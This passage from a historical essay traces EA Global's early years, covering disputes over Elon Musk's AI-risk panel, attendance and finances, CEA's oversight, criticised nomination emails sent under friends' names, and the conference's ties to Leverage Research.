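Vaughan accepted the facts but disputed the motive. He said the team had scheduled nothing at the same time as Musk because hardly anyone would have gone, and it is rude to give a speaker an empty room. Musk's panel did fill the main hall, and the overflow room was standing room only. Vaughan acknowledged that the team had pursued Musk and had not secured anyone as famous from global poverty. He said they had tried to get Bill Gates, and he could think of nobody else in that field who was as well known and whom they could realistically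 have got. He had his own views on which causes mattered most, but denied designing the programme to steer the movement towards them.

If the approach to Gates was serious, it suggests that the organisers cared more about fame than about AI, which fits Vaughan's stated aim in 2014 of attracting newcomers and publicity. It does not fully explain why they put Musk, who also ran an electric car company and a rocket company, on a panel with three specialists in AI risk. But given his $10 million pledge, AI risk was the obvious subject for him at a conference about philanthropy.

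Another commenter thought Hoffman and Vaughan could both be right. Musk's presence had tilted the programme moderately towards AI. The audience was already keen on AI and the far future, because effective altruists who care about AI tend to move to the Bay Area. The people who called poverty a rounding error were a minority, but a larger one than usual. Any one of these would probably have been fine, but together they left some attendees feeling misled.

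The commenter had attended EA Global in Oxford later that August and cared very little about AI risk at the time. The same team ran that event and held the same private opinions, but as far as the commenter knew, nobody there had the same complaint. Although this is one person's impression, it counts against the idea that the organisers' beliefs were the main cause. The commenter had some sympathy for the view that CEA should have foreseen the problem in the Bay Area and compensated for it, but admitted this was easy to say with hindsight.

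Hoffman agreed that the 2016 conference was better balanced, but said his main concern had always been the gap between how the movement advertised itself and what its most committed members believed. He said the introduction on EffectiveAltruism.org was still mostly about global poverty in 2017 and stressed measurement and proven results, which would be a strange way to persuade anyone to worry about AI. The other commenter replied that organisers in London already made a point of telling newcomers about the range of causes, since even a brilliant five-minute pitch for fighting poverty was useless or even harmful if the next person the newcomer met cared only about AI.

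## How did EA Global differ from the summits in scale, control and name?

EA Global was much bigger than the summits, mainly because there were three conferences instead of one. In its winter appeal at the end of 2015, EA Outreach told donors that it had increased total attendance by 400% over the previous year's summit, which means five times as many people. Leverage had expected 175 people at the 2014 summit. If they all came, the three EA Global conferences drew about 875 people in total, or an average of about 290 each, 1.7 times the size of the summit.

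The combined total of 875 is hard to check because EA Outreach doesn't seem to have published a head count for any of the three conferences. The best evidence comes from Amy Labenz (2016), who ran the following year's conference in Berkeley. She reported just over 1,000 attendees and called it the movement's largest gathering to date, so no single conference in 2015 can have been bigger than that, and the combined total is plausible. It may count visits rather than people, though, because the organisers had encouraged people to attend more than one conference.

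### Melbourne and Oxford

The Melbourne conference ran from 14 to 16 August. Ten years later, an attendee who had arrived knowing nobody remembered it as small and simple, catered with carrot sticks, corn chips and hummus. They also called it hugely influential, and had gone on to work with many of the people in the conference photo. Their description sounds more like Holly Morgan's week in the Bay Area house than like the crowd at Google.

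Several of the Melbourne sessions were about philosophy. Peter Singer spoke on how to give more effectively. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves presented some theory on choosing between causes in a talk called *Repugnant Interventions* (Greaves, 2015). Both then joined David Pearce and Justin Oakley for a panel, *Philosophy and effective altruism*, which covered ideas people could use immediately as well as the endpoints that different ethical theories might imply.

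The Oxford event followed on 28 to 30 August. Alterman promoted it with the names of Dan Ariely, the behavioural economist who wrote *Predictably Irrational*, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. After that year's $200 price cut, a full-price ticket presumably cost about $400.

But list prices are a poor guide to what people paid. Labenz said that in 2016 the organisers set the posted price well above what they expected the average attendee to pay. They took $100 off for students and gave some financial aid to everyone who applied. Tickets and sponsorship brought in about $230,000 that year, or roughly $230 per attendee. Attendees still complained about the posted price, and Labenz thought it might discourage people who needed help but hesitated to ask.

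### Who made the decisions

Leverage ran the summits by itself, and no public record shows anyone outside it having a formal say over the speakers, admissions or budget. EA Outreach was formally part of CEA, but in 2015 it operated much like a small organisation of its own, raising its own money and calling Kerry Vaughan its CEO. Oliver Habryka (2015) wrote in *What EAO has been doing, what it is planning to do* that EA Outreach had fewer than three people for most of the year and six by the end. Some of them shared an office with CFAR and MIRI.

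Control formally moved from a Bay Area research group to an Oxford charity, but in practice one small team handed over to another that included some of the same people. Habryka, for example, helped organise both the 2014 summit and EA Global 2015.

Leaders at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) do not seem to have watched the new team very closely. On its *Mistakes we've made* page, last updated in January 2024, CEA acknowledges that in 2016 its leaders gave US staff little oversight and did not follow most of their work. The admission doesn't cover 2015 specifically, but there is no sign that oversight was any tighter then.

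EA Outreach's finances had improved a lot. A year after hoping to raise £139,000, it had $353,500 in hand and wanted another $131,788 to cover its minimum budget. The donors included Singer, Tallinn and Daniel Dewey, all of whom had been on stage or on the programme that summer. Another donor gave $10,600, half of his giving for the year, after hearing Vaughan and Tyler Alterman explain at EA Global how they hoped to put a movement-builder in every major US city. The conference brought in donations for its own organisers, which may be one reason they were happy to risk a loss on it.

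Habryka's main lesson, in a post for the same fundraising drive, was that EA Outreach had started with the wrong goal. The founders had wanted to grow the movement quickly, but the team had since concluded that growth alone was not the best focus. Habryka wrote that the 2015 projects had been useful but not really driven by a larger vision. The team now aimed to study the movement and guide it towards more impact.

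Habryka gave two reasons for having an organisation devoted to this. As the movement grew, its groups could no longer keep up with each other through individual conversations, and it would take less work for one team to follow the news and summarise it for everyone. He also thought that people reason badly about their own tribe and propose rules that feel fair but happen to favour themselves. A dedicated team would have time to run surveys and consult outsiders, although he admitted that the problem might be impossible to solve.

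The case for sharing information is good, but the argument about bias is weaker. A team funded by donations to movement building has its own reasons to think the movement needs guiding, and having more time to think does not remove them. Coordination between EA groups also needed work. Habryka had praised them for coordinating their fundraisers, but a reader complained that every organisation they supported was fundraising at the same time. Another commenter, apparently from CEA, replied that they hadn't known how many groups were planning December appeals.

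CEA took firmer control in 2016, when it merged its teams. Labenz was executive producer and curator, Habryka directed the programme and Vaughan directed the marketing. CEA's leadership set the financial goals, which were to spend carefully, keep tickets affordable and roughly break even. The conference cost about $250,000, excluding staff time and travel, and Labenz expected CEA to cover $20,000 of that. Her team received 2,152 applications for 1,000 places. To choose about 80 speakers, it drew up a master list with CEA staff and leaders from the wider movement.

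Some of these choices were reactions to Mountain View. Attendees had complained that earlier events were too focused on specific causes, so the 2016 team made building an intellectual community one of its three goals. It also put less effort into finding famous speakers. Labenz thought Elon Musk had become the face of EA Global 2015 because the organisers featured him in their marketing, even though he had only taken part in "an AI side event". That description is odd because, according to Vaughan, nothing else was scheduled at the same time as Musk's panel.

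Changing the owner did little by itself to broaden the group choosing the talks. CEA later acknowledged that both the 2015 and 2016 conferences lacked strong content on animal advocacy, because the organisers did not work in the field and had not sought enough advice from people who did. It hired a consultant from the field in 2017, and since 2018 a panel of experts from different cause areas has advised it on content.

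### The name and the marketing

The new name suited a year when the same team was trying to make effective altruism famous. EA Outreach reported selling more than 17,000 copies of the two books it was promoting, William MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* and Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do*. Both authors also spoke at EA Global, and Singer's Melbourne talk, *The most good you should do*, had almost the same title as his book.

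CEA also let local organisers use the name. According to its own chronology, in 2016 it began helping them run conferences called EA Global X, usually shortened to EAGx. Leverage had never had a similar programme. This spread the work, but CEA did not always do its share, and the organisers of that year's Berkeley event named unresponsive CEA staff as a low point.

The marketing became more aggressive as the main conference grew. Alterman had already asked readers to nominate friends in the 2015 announcement. In 2016 CEA publicly committed to a large conference, but problems with its email system then led to low ticket sales. CEA pushed hard to fill about 1,000 places, nearly six times as many as Leverage had planned for in 2014.

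Anyone nominated by a friend could receive three automated emails. If they had not applied or clicked a link by the third, it came under the friend's name, followed by "via EAG". A forum user called Kit, who had nominated 12 people, objected in the comments under *Ideas for Future Effective Altruism Conferences* (Gooen, 2016). He said the conference was the best weekend he could remember, but that the marketing had been dishonest. He had not written the emails sent in his name, and he estimated that they had persuaded "approximately -1" of the 12 to come. He also complained of fake deadlines and flattering messages made to look personal.

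Vaughan replied that he and a colleague had thought carefully about the message and decided it wasn't deceptive. The sender line included "via EAG", the address belonged to the conference, and the text made clear that the organisers had written it. He said the deadlines were real dates by which people could apply to get a faster decision, but admitted that some emails had not explained this properly. He also called one set of emails, written by an intern, a mistake.

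Kit accepted the explanation of the deadlines and withdrew the word "fake". He did not accept the rest, because a message under his name implied that he endorsed it. Other commenters agreed. One said such a message would have felt like a major violation, and suggested the organisers could have asked people to write to their friends themselves. Vaughan said he had become less inclined to send such messages, although he still thought the case was less clear than his critics did.

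The critics were right to object to a friend's name in the sender line. Many people decide whether to open an email by looking at the sender's name, so an explanation inside the email comes too late. The temptation is understandable, though, because a friend's name makes a cold email look personal. CEA's *Review of EA Global 2016 marketing* recommends rewarding people for nominations but reports little success with cold emails.

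CEA eventually judged the campaign more harshly than Kit had. On its list of mistakes, it calls some of the messages dishonest, giving as examples the emails "from" other people and "fake deadlines". Kit had taken back the charge about deadlines.

### How complete was the separation?

CEA and Leverage continued to work together for about three years. According to CEA, Leverage helped and advised on the first few years of EA Global and provided work space for the conference and for a staff retreat. A few people worked on projects for both organisations at once. CEA also acknowledged that the joint work caused significant disagreement among its staff.

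The Pareto Fellowship, a training programme for students and people early in their careers, was the most disputed of these projects. In the summer of 2016, about 20 fellows spent roughly three months in Leverage's building, and some helped at EA Global that August. CEA describes the fellowship as its own programme, run by two of its US staff, but says that Leverage and its sister organisation, Paradigm Academy, supplied the location and much of the content. Critics say Leverage had a larger role, and a 2026 forum comment described the fellowship as run largely by Leverage.

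The two descriptions differ less than they seem to, because the organisations were not clearly separate. One applicant wrote in the comments under *Leverage Research* that Alterman and Peter Buckley had interviewed them. Both interviewers were on Habryka's list of the EA Outreach team, but Alterman had come from Leverage. The applicant said the interviewers spent about 25 minutes teaching "belief reporting", an introspection exercise that Leverage also used, and that the interview felt humiliating and manipulative.

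Whoever was in charge, CEA did not make the arrangement clear. Some fellows learned of Leverage's involvement only when they arrived. CEA also left it out of its list of mistakes at first, and added it after readers complained. According to the list, participants generally rated Leverage's content well, but some were uncomfortable with how much of it there was.

The old name came back in 2018, when Paradigm Academy hosted a new EA Summit. Buckley, who had helped with EA Global in 2015 and 2016, organised it with Mindy McTeigue to encourage more movement building. CEA was one of the event's fiscal sponsors and sent a speaker. Tara MacAulay, who had stepped down as CEA's chief executive about nine months earlier, paid for part of the event herself. She did not think Leverage was a good use of the movement's money, but she thought the hostility towards it was unwarranted. One organiser's list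 of speakers included Morgan, who had kept a diary of the 2013 summit.

This was also the last collaboration between CEA and Leverage. CEA says it has not worked with Leverage since 2018, a decision it links to changes in its staff and leadership. The following year, Hesketh-Rowe promised on behalf of Leverage and Paradigm that neither would run more projects to build the EA movement.

By then she and Vaughan had both left CEA, and both went to work for Leverage. Their moves are the basis for the most serious claim about the relationship. The 2026 comment called Leverage a cult and said it had gained "full control" of CEA in 2018, when "one of its members", Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, became chief executive.

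Hesketh-Rowe's account contradicts this. In 2019 comments under *Leverage Research*, she wrote that she had left CEA, spent the summer researching what to do next, and only then decided to join Leverage. She described at least five months of discussion and research. She had already used some of Leverage's introspection techniques and found them helpful, but that did not make her a member.

Replies to the 2026 comment were mostly sceptical. One person pointed out that both Hesketh-Rowe and Vaughan had denied being involved with Leverage before they left CEA. A CEA employee, giving a personal impression, thought something closer to the reverse had happened, with individual CEA people becoming interested in Leverage. The original commenter quoted Habryka in reply, who had written that Leverage "approximately succeeded at a corporate takeover" by placing CEA's top two people. The CEA employee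 still disliked the word "takeover", but acknowledged that Habryka had been there at the time.

There is some evidence of contact before the moves. In August 2018, while Vaughan was still at CEA, Geoff Anders wrote that Vaughan had persuaded him the previous month to change Leverage's approach to public relations. This shows that a senior CEA staff member was advising Leverage, not that Leverage was directing CEA, and nobody in the 2026 thread named a decision that CEA made on Leverage's behalf. On the public evidence, "full control" is much too strong, but the two organisations were closer in 2018 than an outsider would have guessed from the conference's name.

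### EA Global since then

By EA Global's tenth anniversary in August 2025, CEA had run 24 of the conferences. It counts more than 18,000 attendees since 2018, in five cities and online. The number of different people is probably much lower, since many attend more than once, and one staff member had been to ten. Attendees gave the conferences an average rating of 8.6 out of 10. The next EA Global was due in New York that October, and CEA listed 14 other conferences for the rest of the year, with at least one on every populated continent.

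CEA's anniversary post dates the series from 2015, when it "began as an experiment" to bring together a young and mostly virtual community. Neither the post nor CEA's official chronology mentions the summits or Leverage, which had already brought that community together twice. Anders dates the series from 2013, with what he calls the first large EA conference, and treats EA Global as a new name for the series he handed over. One reply to the 2026 comment went back further, to Giving What We Can's weekends away in Wales.

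The 2015 date is correct for the series' name and owner, but Anders gives the better account of its origin. The organisers introduced EA Global as that year's summit under a new name. CEA also agrees with him. In its entry on the Pareto Fellowship, it credits Leverage with starting the series that CEA "expanded and turned into" EA Global.
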